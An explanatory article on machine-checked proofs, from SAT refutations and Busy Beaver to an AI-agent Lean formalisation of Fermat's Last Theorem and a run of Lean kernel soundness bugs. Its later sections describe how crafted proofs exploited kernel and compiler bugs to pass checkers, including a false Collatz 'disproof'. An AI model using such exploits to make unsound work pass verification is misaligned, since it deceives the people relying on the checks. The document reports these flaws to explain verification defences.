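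The checker only follows values that the clauses force, so it never has to guess. Suppose clause 4 were removed, so that making a and b both true satisfied the formula, and a faulty solver still recorded the same two lines. The checker would correctly accept "a", then work out that b is true, find no contradiction, and reject the empty clause.

### Two hundred terabytes

A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. Ronald Graham offered a prize for settling whether the whole numbers could be split into two groups so that neither contains a complete triple. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved that they cannot, in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) explains that such a split is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not once 7,825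 is included.

The formula has one variable for each number that matters, true for one group and false for the other. The triple 3, 4, 5 gives two clauses, one requiring at least one of its three variables to be true and the other requiring at least one to be false. A published split is enough to show that the numbers up to 7,824 can be divided, because a reader's computer can test it against fewer than ten thousand triples in an instant. Showing that the numbers up to 7,825 cannot be divided means excluding 2^7825 splits, a number with 2,356 digits. Heule and colleagues used a program that divided the problem into a million cases and refuted them all in about two days on 800 processor cores. The refutation came to almost 200 terabytes, and they published a 68-gigabyte certificate from which anyone can reconstruct it.

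Heule and colleagues checked the refutation by computer, but their checker was an ordinary program. Such programs use complicated shortcuts to get through large files quickly, and a bug could make one accept a false refutation. The refutation takes up 200 terabytes, so nobody could catch the error by reading it. One remedy is to prove that the checker never accepts a false refutation, as Gonthier proved his test for reducibility correct.

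*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) applied a checker of this kind to the Pythagorean problem. Re-solving the million cases took 508 processor days. A conversion program then took 871 days to add details to the record, such as which clauses each step uses, so that the verified checker would not have to search for them. This expanded the record from 175 to 389 terabytes. The verified checker took 2,608 days to check it, about five times as long as the solver. Confirming that the million cases cover every possibility took only twelve minutes. The check is worth running despite the time it takes, because the checker is trustworthy. A short certificate would be better, but nobody has found one.

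An even larger refutation, in 2017, concerned Schur numbers. The Schur number for k groups is the largest n for which the numbers from 1 to n can be split into k groups with no group containing two numbers and their sum. (The two numbers may be the same, so 1 and 2 cannot be together.) For two groups the answer is 4, and a person can show this in a few steps. Put 1 in group A. Then 2 must go in B, since 1 + 1 = 2, and 4 must go in A, since 2 + 2 = 4. So 5 must go in B, since 1 + 4 = 5. Now 3 fits in neither group, because 1 + 3 = 4 rules out A and 2 + 3 = 5 rules out B. Without 5, the numbers can be split into {1, 4} and {2, 3}.

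The whole numbers from 1 to 160 can be split into five groups so that no group contains a solution to a + b = c, and 160 is the largest number for which this works. Marijn Heule's proof that 161 is impossible takes up two petabytes, ten times as much as the proof for the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, and he checked all of it with a formally verified program.

These checks establish only that a particular formula is unsatisfiable. The theorem about numbers follows only if the formula encodes the problem correctly, a condition that *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* states explicitly. If the program that wrote the clauses had wrongly included 3, 4 and 6 as a triple, the formula would have been stricter than the real problem, and a correct refutation of it would have proved nothing about 7,825. The program that writes the clauses is far shorter than the solver, so people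 can review it, but they can also prove the translation correct inside a proof assistant. In July 2024 Vasilii Nesterov announced a Lean formalisation of the theorem that four colours are not enough to colour every point of the plane so that points exactly one unit apart have different colours. The formal proof uses SAT solvers for the finite part, but the formal statement is about points in the plane, and Lean checks how the formula relates to it.

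### Chess endings nobody can explain

An endgame tablebase gives the result of perfect play for every chess position with a small number of pieces. Programs build one backwards, starting from all the checkmates. They mark the positions from which a player can force checkmate in one move, then in two, and continue until they find no more. Tablebases for seven pieces, counting the kings, cover over 400 trillion positions. In the longest win among them, a king, queen and pawn take 549 moves to beat a king, rook, bishop and knight.

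Strong players cannot say what most of those moves are for. The chess writer Tim Krabbé said about an earlier ending, won in 262 moves, that a grandmaster understands the moves no better than someone who learned chess the day before. A player can still use the table to win, because it gives the right move at each turn.

Users can also check the entries against each other. If the table gives White a win in ten, at least one move must lead to a position where Black loses in nine more moves, and no move may lead to a faster win. Where Black is to move and losing, every legal move must lead to a position that White wins. If every entry passes tests like these, including the entries for positions after a capture, the table is correct under the rules that the checking program uses. Checking the entire table this way takes a lot of computation, but a user who doubts one claimed win can follow it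 against every defence for a few moves.

In 2005 Joe Hurd used the proof assistant HOL4 to construct tables for all chess endings with four pieces and no pawns, and to prove that the tables follow from the rules of chess. The large tables that players consult have no such proof. Many of them also leave out the tournament rule that lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, so many of the longest wins would be draws in a tournament.

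### The fifth Busy Beaver number

A chess ending has a finite number of positions, so a computer can eventually check them all, but a single Turing machine can run forever. Turing machines are simple theoretical computers that Alan Turing described in 1936. Each one reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time. For each internal state and each symbol the machine might read, a table specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next, or that the machine should halt. The Busy Beaver number S(n) is the largest number of steps that a machine with n states and two symbols can take before halting, if it starts on a tape of zeros. No program can compute S(n) for every n.

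With five states, the table has ten entries and each entry has 21 options, so there are about 17 trillion machines. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found one that halts after 47,176,870 steps. Anyone can confirm this by running it on a laptop, which takes less than a second. To prove that this is the maximum, someone has to show that every machine still running after that many steps will never halt.

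*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves its result in Coq. The proof fills in a machine's table only as the machine needs each entry, and treats machines that differ only in the names of their states as the same. That leaves 181,385,789 machines, and the proof establishes whether each one halts. General methods settle most of the non-halting machines, for example by detecting that a machine keeps repeating the same pattern further along the tape. Programs apply these methods, and Coq checks a proof that each program's "never halts" verdicts are right. A few machines needed individual proofs. One of them, Skelet #1, settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 10^51 steps, so nobody could have found the pattern by simply running the machine.

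The fifth Busy Beaver value was the first to be determined in over forty years and the first with a formal proof. The work came from an online collaboration, many of whose members had no academic position. A contributor known as mxdys completed the Coq proof in 2024. The others did not know who mxdys was, but they did not need to, because Coq had checked the proof.

The proof establishes the number for five states, but more computing power alone would not extend it to six. In 2024 members of the collaboration found a six-state machine, which they named Antihydra, that halts only if a certain sequence of numbers at some point contains more than twice as many odd terms as even ones. The sequence looks random, and they knew of no way to prove that this imbalance never occurs.

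## The computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem turns any supposed solution of a^n + b^n = c^n, with n greater than 2, into a curve that cannot exist. In August 2026, a team of AI agents at Anthropic took eleven days to write a proof along the same lines in Lean, down to the axioms.

### From a solution to a contradiction

Mathematicians only need to prove the theorem for exponent 4, which Fermat did himself, and for odd primes. Every other exponent above 2 is a multiple of one of these. A solution for exponent 15, for example, would give one for exponent 5, because a^15 = (a^3)^5.

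So suppose that a^p + b^p = c^p for some prime p of at least 5. In the 1980s the German mathematician Gerhard Frey studied the curve that such a solution would produce:

y² = x(x − a^p)(x + b^p)

This is an elliptic curve, which here means that y² equals a cubic expression in x with three different roots. The roots are 0, a^p and −b^p, so the gaps between them are a^p, b^p and a^p + b^p = c^p. All three gaps are perfect p-th powers, which is so unusual that Frey suspected the curve could not be "modular".

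A simpler curve, y² + y = x³ − x², shows what modular means. Choose a prime q and count the pairs (x, y), with both numbers between 0 and q − 1, that satisfy the equation when only remainders on division by q matter. Then subtract the count from q. For q = 2, 3, 5 and 7 there are 4, 4, 4 and 9 pairs, so the results are −2, −1, 1 and −2. Now multiply out this infinite product:

t × (1 − t)²(1 − t²)²(1 − t³)²… × (1 − t^11)²(1 − t^22)²(1 − t^33)²…

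= t − 2t² − t³ + 2t⁴ + t⁵ + 2t⁶ − 2t⁷ + …

The coefficients of t², t³, t⁵ and t⁷ are also −2, −1, 1 and −2, and the numbers match for every other prime too. The series is a modular form, a function with very many symmetries. A whole number called the level, 11 in this case, determines which symmetries it has. An elliptic curve is modular if its counts match the coefficients of some modular form of this kind.

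Wiles proved that all semistable elliptic curves, including Frey's, are modular. The form that matches Frey's curve would have a level equal to the product of the primes that divide abc. The discriminant of an elliptic curve is a number calculated from the gaps between the roots, and for Frey's curve it is (abc)^(2p)/2^8. The American mathematician Ken Ribet had already shown that if an odd prime q appears in the discriminant to a power that is a multiple of p, there is another form, without q in its level, that still matches the curve's counts up to multiples of p. Every odd prime that divides abc meets this condition, because the gaps are p-th powers. Removing these primes one by one leaves a form of level 2. But no form of this kind exists below level 11, so the solution a, b, c cannot exist.

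### The modularity proof and its gap

Elliptic curves have a rule for adding two points to get a third. The points P for which P + P + P is zero have coordinates that are algebraic numbers, and the symmetries of those numbers shuffle the points among themselves. The record of this shuffling, called the curve's mod 3 representation, determines the curve's counts up to multiples of 3. It is irreducible if no smaller family of these points, closed under addition, always gets shuffled into itself. (Ribet's theorem requires the mod p representation of Frey's curve to be irreducible, and work by Barry Mazur from the 1970s guarantees this.)

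Wiles started from a theorem of Robert Langlands and Jerrold Tunnell. If the curve's mod 3 representation is irreducible, the theorem gives a modular form that matches the curve's counts up to multiples of 3. To prove an exact match, he compared two algebraic objects called R and T. R describes every representation that extends the mod 3 one and satisfies certain conditions, and T describes those that come from modular forms. If R = T, all the representations R describes come from modular forms, including the curve's own.

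When the mod 3 representation is reducible, Wiles's proof switches to the prime 5. It uses a second curve that has the same mod 5 representation but an irreducible mod 3 representation. The first argument shows that this second curve is modular, so the shared mod 5 representation comes from a modular form. The step from R to T then uses the prime 5 instead of 3.

Wiles presented the proof in three lectures in June 1993, and several mathematicians began to check it. Anthropic recounts in its announcement of the Lean proof that a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap after two months. To prove R = T, Wiles needed an upper bound on the size of a certain group, but his method for finding one did not work in the case he needed. He spent a year on the problem, first alone and then with his former student Richard Taylor. He was close to giving up when he saw that an approach he had discarded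 could repair the proof. The repair introduces extra primes, now called Taylor–Wiles primes, that make R and T easier to compare.

### Kevin Buzzard's project

Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, leads a project to formalise a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. As a graduate student, he went to the first of Wiles's three 1993 lectures, found it incomprehensible and skipped the other two. The Dutch computer scientist Jan Bergstra had proposed formalising Wiles's proof about a decade after its publication. By the time Buzzard began, according to Lean's page on his project, the theorem was the only item on Freek Wiedijk's list of 100 formalisation challenges that nobody had completed.

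A British research council, the EPSRC, gave Buzzard £1 million for work from October 2024 to September 2029. *Fermat's Last Theorem Blueprint* describes the project's plan to prove by 2029 that the theorem follows from results known by the end of the 1980s. The project assumes those results for now, and Buzzard did not promise a complete proof within the grant period. The assumed results include Mazur's theorem on which points of finite order an elliptic curve over the rational numbers can have, Langlands's "cyclic base change" theorem, and the existence of representations attached to a more general type of modular form.

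Buzzard's team plans to reach that goal using methods developed since 1995, although reducing Wiles's own papers to the works they cite would be another way. Imperial College London's *Fermat's Last Theorem*, the project's public repository, credits the plan almost entirely to Richard Taylor. The plan avoids both Langlands–Tunnell and Ribet's theorem, and the team aims to prove a more general version of the step from R to T. People review every contribution, and the parts useful elsewhere go into Mathlib. The blueprint for this first phase alone is 86 pages long.

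### The run of August 2026

Tianyi Peng works at Anthropic and has a research group at Columbia University that builds tools for formalisation. He wanted to see how far Claude could get with the theorem. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Work from those attempts makes up about 7 per cent of the final proof, not counting boilerplate.

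The successful attempt used Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and his collaborators had built. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prove2Me* that letting many agents fill in the "sorry" placeholders in a shared set of files works badly, because Lean has to recompile everything that depends on a changed file and agents working on related files get in each other's way. Prove2Me therefore stores statements and proofs separately. Each theorem has a card with a description in ordinary language and a formal statement, which nobody can change after publication. A proof is a separate file containing a theorem of exactly the same type, with no "sorry" and no new axioms.

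A proof may use other cards, including unproved ones. An agent facing a hard theorem can state several easier ones, prove that the hard one follows from them, and leave the easier ones for other agents. If a statement is false, an agent can submit a proof of its negation instead. When every card that a theorem's proof depends on has been proved, the platform marks the theorem as proved.

The run began in the early hours of 7 August and ended at 10 pm on 17 August, New York time. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* gives a timeline, which follows the classical argument but not in its logical order:

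| Day | What the agents proved |
|---|---|
| 1 | The existence of the Taylor–Wiles primes |
| 2 | The switch from 3 to 5 |
| 5 | The part of Mazur's work that shows the representation of Frey's curve is irreducible |
| 8 | The central step of Ribet's argument |
| 11, morning | The case of Langlands–Tunnell that the proof needs |
| 11, evening | The rest of Ribet's argument, R = T and Fermat's Last Theorem |

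The last three results fell within a minute of each other, because all of them had been waiting for the same unproved card.

The agents often greatly overestimated how long the work would take. On the morning of Day 5, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of Mazur's argument would take one to three weeks, and they finished it that night. On Day 10, an agent took two hours and sixteen minutes to complete a step estimated at weeks in the plan. A proof it had written a few days earlier already contained the hard part.

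The agents wrote nearly all the statements as well as the proofs, and some of the statements were false. Other agents usually reviewed a statement before anyone worked on it, but they made mistakes too. On the last morning, an agent reported that it had approved a false lemma, which another agent had then refuted by working out a case that the reviewer "had argued instead of computed". That evening, an agent objected to another lemma that had passed review. The argument for it assumed that if r times one map equals r times another, the two maps are the same. This rule holds for ordinary numbers when r is not 0, but it can fail for points on an elliptic curve. It also fails on a twelve-hour clock, where doubling 1 and doubling 7 both give 2. About an hour and a half before the run ended, the reviewing agent rechecked its argument, agreed that it was wrong and decided to post a correction.

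The kernel would have rejected any proof of these false lemmas, but agents could still have wasted a lot of time trying to prove them or building other work on them. After one such error on Day 9, the agents corrected the statement and proved everything in that branch of the argument in under three hours.

### What people contributed

People at Anthropic wrote the one-line statement of the final theorem and no other Lean. They wrote no mathematics, but they occasionally encouraged the agents or told them what to do first. One of Peng's instructions was "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority", referring to one of the geometric objects the proof needs.

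Much more of the human contribution came before the run. The agents followed a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor, and they built on Mathlib. The opening reduction comes from the blueprint of Buzzard's project, and 106 files are adapted from code in that project and an earlier one, flt-regular.

The earlier project, flt-regular, fills a gap in the argument. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, Buzzard points out that the agents formalised enough of Mazur's work to handle prime exponents from 17 upwards, but not smaller ones. Those smaller primes are all "regular" (the first prime that is not is 37), a technical condition that makes a much older proof work. flt-regular had already formalised that proof, so the two arguments together cover every exponent.

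The agents ran on an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. They produced about six billion tokens (the word fragments a language model writes in), or about 200,000 for each theorem in the final proof. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* calculates that this output would cost $300,000 at Fable 5.1's list price. Anthropic probably paid a different amount, since a company does not pay list price for its own model. The estimate also leaves out the failed attempts.

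### From "Proved" to a checked proof

About twenty-five minutes after the platform marked the theorem as proved, a team member asked in the group chat whether all of it was now formalised. One of the agents replied that the honest description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

The agent was careful because Prove2Me compiles one card at a time and takes the statements of the cards beneath that card as given. This lets many agents work in parallel, but it cannot show that the pieces together form a proof. If the proof of lemma A used lemma B and the proof of B used A, both would pass when checked separately, although neither lemma would have been proved. A card could also pass on the platform and then fail to fit with the others because Lean had processed them differently.

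The next morning the team recompiled all 29,511 cards from source outside the platform to confirm that every proof matched its card, that it relied only on Lean's three standard axioms and the cards it named, and that no dependencies were circular.

The day after, the team built everything as a single Lean project, so that each theorem rested on the actual proofs of the others instead of on placeholders. The build fails if the final theorem depends on a "sorry" or on any axiom beyond the standard three. Five days after Anthropic's announcement, the security firm Trail of Bits published a short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that shows why this test is useful. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that the "proof" exploited a bug in Lean's compiler. It received the usual ticks in the editor, but its list of axioms included a fourth.

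The build also derives Mathlib's statement of the theorem from the one the agents proved. Anthropic then ran comparator, a tool that checks a solution against a trusted statement. Comparator confirmed that the theorem matched the one in a reference file that uses only Mathlib, and replayed the whole proof through Lean's kernel. Nanoda, a separately written kernel, also accepted every declaration. Anthropic had modified nanoda to make it faster and published the changes, which do not alter its type-checking rules.

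Buzzard compiled the code himself and ran comparator on it, with the same result. The project is too large for an ordinary computer, so Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 500 gigabytes of memory. The Next Web reports that he also checked for cheating by having an AI agent list every line of the code that was neither a definition nor a proof. He read the roughly one hundred lines it found and saw that they defined a tactic the agents had written for convenience. He considers it extremely unlikely that the proof relies on a trick, partly because the code plainly develops the mathematics that a real proof would need.

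It is less clear which version of Lean checked the released proof, which matters because developers fixed faults in Lean's kernel in July 2026. Anthropic's account mentions moving the project from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, but it does not state which version ran the check or whether that version included the July fixes. According to The Next Web, Buzzard says that OpenAI's models reviewed Lean's code and found no soundness bugs in the version used, but the article does not identify the version. Lean projects normally record their version in a text file, so anyone with a copy of the repository can look it up. The version matters less because nanoda, which does not share Lean's code, also accepted the proof.

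### Limits of the released code

The final theorem is proved in full generality, but most of the famous results used to prove it are not. The agents proved Mazur's theorem, Ribet's theorem and the Langlands–Tunnell theorem only in the cases that the argument requires. The project's documentation warns against citing any of them as a formalisation of the general theorem.

Some definitions also differ from those in the literature. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, had one AI agent compare selected parts of the code with the papers and a second agent challenge the first agent's report. Darmon, Diamond and Taylor define a modular elliptic curve through geometric conditions, one of which is that a certain standard curve can be mapped onto it. The Lean code instead requires a modular form whose coefficients match the curve's counts, as in the example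 of y² + y = x³ − x². Mathematicians know that the two definitions agree, but the audit found no proof of this in the code, so someone who needed the geometric version could not take it directly from the code. None of the differences Asher investigated revealed an error in Lean or in the papers.

These restrictions do not weaken the final theorem. Its statement uses only whole numbers, addition and powers, so a reader can understand what it claims without knowing how the code defines a modular form. If an intermediate definition had been too weak to support the argument, the agents could not have completed the proof with it.

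The code is hard to learn from or build on. It has about 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, and roughly 2.5 million of them are generated boilerplate. Anthropic removed the agents' comments before publication because they mixed mathematics with bookkeeping. About two weeks after the run, the company asked Claude to compare the code with the Imperial project's code, and it published parts of the answer. By Claude's count, about two in five theorem statements in the proof files also appear word for word in another file, and a fifth of all lines in those files are copies. One basic lemma appears in more than 300 files.

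Much of this repetition comes from the way the agents worked. Each card had to compile by itself, so an agent that needed a small lemma would often restate it instead of looking for an existing version. Independence made it easy to divide up the work, and the result is code that nobody would want to maintain. A full build takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on 96 processor cores. The move from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 changed about a quarter of the 29,511 proof files, and 5,672 of them needed individual repairs. (An update of this kind does not make an old proof wrong. The script that once produced a proof term may simply stop working.)

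Mathlib could not accept the code as it stands. More than 900 files exceed its length limit of 1,500 lines, and its rules require contributors to understand everything an AI writes for them. Its reviewers already have too much to read, with more than 2,600 proposed changes open in mid-2026. Claude suggested that people could rewrite the most useful parts for Mathlib, such as the theory of modular curves, and consult the agents' files as a reference.

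### What the run adds

Very few people had doubted the theorem. Buzzard writes on Xena that he was already 99.9 per cent sure of the proof, and that most number theorists were completely sure. In his view the formalisation follows the early literature faithfully and "adds nothing" to it mathematically.

The proof is news because it shows how quickly a machine can now formalise mathematics of this depth. Buzzard's project had set aside five years to reach the results of the 1980s, and the agents went all the way to the axioms in eleven days, covering what he describes as thousands of pages of literature. He expects AI systems to begin formalising new research as mathematicians produce it, and to expose papers that depend on results "known to the experts" that nobody has written down. He is particularly curious about the Langlands program, a large web of theorems and conjectures that includes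 modularity, because he is not confident that all of its published arguments are complete.

Wiles's proof may make the method look better than it is, however. Experts had repaired, simplified and taught it for thirty years, and the agents could follow an exposition that left few serious questions open. A recent paper may not have had that work done on it. If agents fail to formalise such a paper, readers will not know at first whether the paper has a gap or the agents are not good enough. A proof by an agent that one of the paper's lemmas is false would be stronger evidence of a gap.

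People also disagreed about how much Prove2Me had contributed to the result. DAPLab, the Columbia laboratory where Peng and some of his collaborators work, took the result as evidence that the environment in which agents work matters as much as the model. The Next Web drew the same conclusion because the early attempts, made without the platform, had failed.

A second run in November weakened that argument. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents reproduced the formal proof with ordinary programming tools and a shared database. A Russian news report, *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), gives the details. The run took 28.7 hours and used a third as many output tokens as the first, and the proof was a seventh as long. One agent led the other 999, and within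 ten minutes it set up its own tables in the database for assigning tasks and sharing notes.

The Langlands–Tunnell theorem was the hardest part. One agent had estimated the chance of finishing it at below 1 per cent, but the leader eventually assigned about 750 agents to it. They broke it into 2,418 smaller tasks and finished 18 minutes before Lean confirmed the whole proof.

The second run shows that the length and repetition of the first proof were avoidable. It does not show that agents could have managed without a platform from the beginning, because Anthropic used a newer model and gave the agents an outline of the argument, the definitions, 47 lemmas from the first run and the statements of 59 intermediate results to prove. Choosing those definitions and statements had been a large part of the work in August.

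Individuals may already be able to carry out smaller projects. Anthropic's researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions and Prove2Me to formalise Vinogradov's theorem in three days. The theorem says that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

Buzzard still has most of his own project to do. He promised his funders that he would add the basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib, in a form general enough for other people to use, and he is still submitting them. He also promised an interactive document for exploring the modern proof, which he regards as perhaps the most important part. Anthropic has published a written walk-through and web pages for browsing its code, but they cover the older proof. Buzzard doubts that the company will write a guide to the modern one, since it never formalised that proof and will probably feel that its job is done.

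## Errors in the proof checker and its software

In August 2026, two separately written kernels (the programs that check proofs), Lean's own and nanoda, accepted the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A few weeks earlier, slightly older versions of both had accepted an invalid proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. A kernel depends on other programs and on a processor. The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for a proof that passes the check to be valid.

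### Why one false theorem is enough

A soundness bug is a fault that lets a checker accept a proof of something false, and one such proof is enough to make every statement provable. Suppose a kernel accepts a proof that 0 = 1. It will then accept a proof of "0 = 1 or Fermat's Last Theorem is false", because an "or" statement needs only one true half. But 0 ≠ 1 has an ordinary proof, which rules out the first half, so the second half must hold. Each step is valid, and the same steps work with any other statement in place of the one about Fermat. Lean users call the starting point a proof of False, after a built-in statement that should have no proof.

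Finding such a bug in the kernel does not make earlier theorems wrong. People can run the stored proofs through a repaired kernel to find out whether any of them depends on the bug. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests Lean proof checkers on a common set of proofs, includes Mathlib in that set. The kernel of Lean 4.35, which contains the repairs made in the summer of 2026, still accepts Mathlib.

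### What has to work

The logic a proof checker implements can itself be faulty. In 1971 the logician Per Martin-Löf proposed an ancestor of the type theories that Lean and Rocq use. It had a type of all types, and Jean-Yves Girard soon derived a contradiction from it. Every correct checker for that theory would therefore accept a proof of any statement.

Even if the logic is sound, the kernel can misapply it. It may skip a test, or use a rule where it does not hold, and so accept a term it should reject.

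A kernel can also go wrong when it runs, even if its source code is correct. A bug in the widely used compiler GCC once made the SAT solver MiniSat report that a formula had no solution when it had one. A kernel also depends on its compiler, and on code that other people wrote for managing memory and handling large numbers. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* records problems with both kinds of code. A counter in Lean's memory management could overflow, which could allow a proof of False. Older versions of GMP, the arithmetic library, have bugs that can make Lean's results unsound in rare cases, so Lean no longer builds with them. An earlier fault in Lean's memory handling turned up in the work behind *who watches the watchers*, a blog post about a compression program that ten AI agents had written and proved correct. The proofs assumed that the memory handling was correct.

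A proof checker also depends on the operating system and the hardware. Before version 4.34, Lean could store a truncated file without warning if the disk was full. Roughly one processor in a thousand silently gives wrong results. But such a random fault can produce a false theorem only if the proof is already wrong and the fault occurs at the step where the kernel would have rejected it. It is far more likely to cause a crash or the rejection of a good proof. Anyone still worried can repeat the check on another machine.

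Finally, a person reading the result on a screen can be misled. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, pointed out that an author who redefines a familiar symbol can make Lean display a false-looking equation as proved. Checking the list of axioms or running the proof through the kernel again does not reveal this trick, but comparator catches it.

### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture is about a procedure that starts with a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, or multiplies it by 3 and adds 1 if it is odd, then repeats with the result. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1.

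On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. The proof contained no "sorry", and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. Lawrence Paulson opens *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog Machine Logic, by announcing the refutation as sensational news, then adds that the proof is unfortunately wrong.

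Nobody could tell from the conclusion alone that anything was wrong, because the Collatz conjecture might be false. Three days after Kumar published the proof, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False. This established that something was wrong, since a correct kernel for a consistent logic cannot accept a proof of False. Gopinathan reported the problem, and Lean's developers proposed a fix one hour later. Joachim Breitner reviewed the fix and suggested improvements, and a corrected version of Lean came out the same day.

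Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, then wrote a postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a post on a discussion site. The postmortem describes two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel left out a check in one part of its handling of data-type definitions. Nanoda made that check but failed to verify the name of a type in another kind of expression. The false proof combined the two bugs so that the old version of nanoda would accept the part that Lean's kernel never inspected.

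Jeremy Chen had independently reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda had a fix a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Breitner hypothesizes that both bugs were discovered around the same time because models strong enough to find them had become available.

Someone writing ordinary proofs would not have run into the Lean bug, because triggering it takes a program that hands a definition directly to the kernel, bypassing the part of Lean that normally checks definitions first. De Moura also stresses that the mistake was in the implementation and not in Lean's logic. However, according to the official notice, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*, the bug worked even against comparator. Comparator combined with an up-to-date nanoda would have stopped this proof, so users needed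 to update both kernels.

### Soundness bugs in other systems, and in Lean that summer

Paulson says he is not gloating over Lean's trouble. People have found soundness bugs in his own system, Isabelle, too, and for all he knows someone will find a monstrous one tomorrow. Mark Adams, who wrote HOL Zero, offered $100 for each new soundness-related fault and published a list of all those found, including his own. In a mailing-list discussion with Schmalz, he asked developers of other systems to do the same. In March 2026, work with the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 produced seven proofs of False in Rocq.

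On 22 July 2026, three days before Kumar's publication, Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*, exploiting the bug required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel. Such a program could already cheat in cruder ways, and comparator was not vulnerable.

After the Collatz case, the developers searched the kernel for related problems. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* lists five confirmed soundness bugs, including Hulin's and Kumar's. Two of them could let a false proof pass comparator unless the user also ran a separate checker such as nanoda.

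Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used the company's internal models to find three more routes to False, which the developers closed in the release of 14 September. One used the memory counter. In another, Lean's kernel reused stored answers in a way that let earlier comparisons affect whether it treated two expressions as equal. Nanoda rejected the false proofs that relied on this bug. The third bug made the kernel skip a safeguard when it could not determine what kind of expression it was checking, and both the kernel and nanoda accepted the resulting false proof.

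Anthropic checked its Fermat proof in August, before this release, so both kernels that accepted it very probably had that third bug. This is a weak reason to doubt the theorem, because all three bugs needed deliberately constructed input, and Kevin Buzzard found nothing suspicious when he searched the Fermat code for anything other than definitions and proofs. Rechecking the proof with current versions of the kernels would provide better evidence than his search.

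Eight bugs were confirmed in under eight weeks in a program that people had relied on for years. *Lean4Lean* (2024) explains how faults can survive in well-tested software of this kind. Tests are good at catching common mistakes, but soundness bugs are rare and tend to occur where the developer never considered that anything could go wrong and so never wrote a test. The number of confirmed bugs rose that summer when people with capable AI models began deliberately attacking the kernel.

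For the same reason, the counts are a poor way to rank proof assistants. A system with few known bugs may have a better kernel, or it may have had less scrutiny or less candid developers. Bugs also differ in what they allow, and several of Lean's were useful only to an attacker who could already cheat by other means.

### A false proof that showed in the axiom list

Trail of Bits found the bug behind its short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. The bug was in a function that extracts part of a text string. For certain extreme inputs, the function's logical definition gave an empty string, while the compiled code gave a non-empty one. A user could prove the first result in Lean in the ordinary way and have the second accepted as an axiom through native_decide, which trusts compiled code. The two results contradict each other, so any statement can be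 proved from them, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

In the Trail of Bits case, the kernel correctly confirmed that the theorem followed from an axiom, but the axiom was false. The extra axiom made the flawed proof detectable, whereas the Collatz proof needed none and could pass even comparator. Users can therefore avoid this whole class of errors by refusing proofs that rely on compiled code, but no such simple rule would have excluded the Collatz proof.

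The developers merged a fix for the underlying memory problem about three hours after the report. Fixing the remaining mismatch between the definition and the compiled code took five days.

### Using several checkers

One remedy is to run a proof through more than one kernel. In February 2026 the Arena had five checkers, three of them complete, according to an update from Breitner in a discussion with Mario Carneiro and colleagues. By late November it had 36 entries, including checkers written in COBOL and in the typesetting language TeX, though some entries were variants of the same program. Lean's official kernel, Carneiro's lean4lean and nanoda each reject all 97 of the Arena's invalid proofs. This is reassuring about known tricks, but the Arena doesn't test for tricks that nobody has thought of yet.

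If two checkers each had a one-in-a-million chance of accepting a given false proof, and their errors were independent, the chance of both accepting it would be one in a trillion. Hindustan Times gives the usual reason for confidence in cross-checking, which is that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another. The Arena's results suggest some caution about this, because some parts of the logic are evidently hard for everyone to get right. Nine of the 36 entries accept at least one invalid proof, and six of those nine, from four differently named projects, accept the same one. If each project's mistakes fell on the 97 tests at random, those four would all fail the same test only about once in 15,000 times.

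Copying is another source of shared errors. Lean4lean is written in a different language from the official kernel, but Carneiro based it directly on that kernel, and Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes it as "not really an independent implementation". It inherited the Collatz bug. Nanoda did not have that bug, but it shared the September bug, which lean4lean is believed to have avoided. So using a different programming language protects against a faulty compiler or memory manager but does little to prevent a misunderstanding of the rules. Working from a description of the logic instead of the first author's code helps more with that.

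Even fully independent errors would not have prevented the Collatz proof from being accepted, because it relied on two different bugs. Multiplying small probabilities makes sense when errors occur at random, but not when someone has built a proof to trigger both bugs.

### Proving the checker correct

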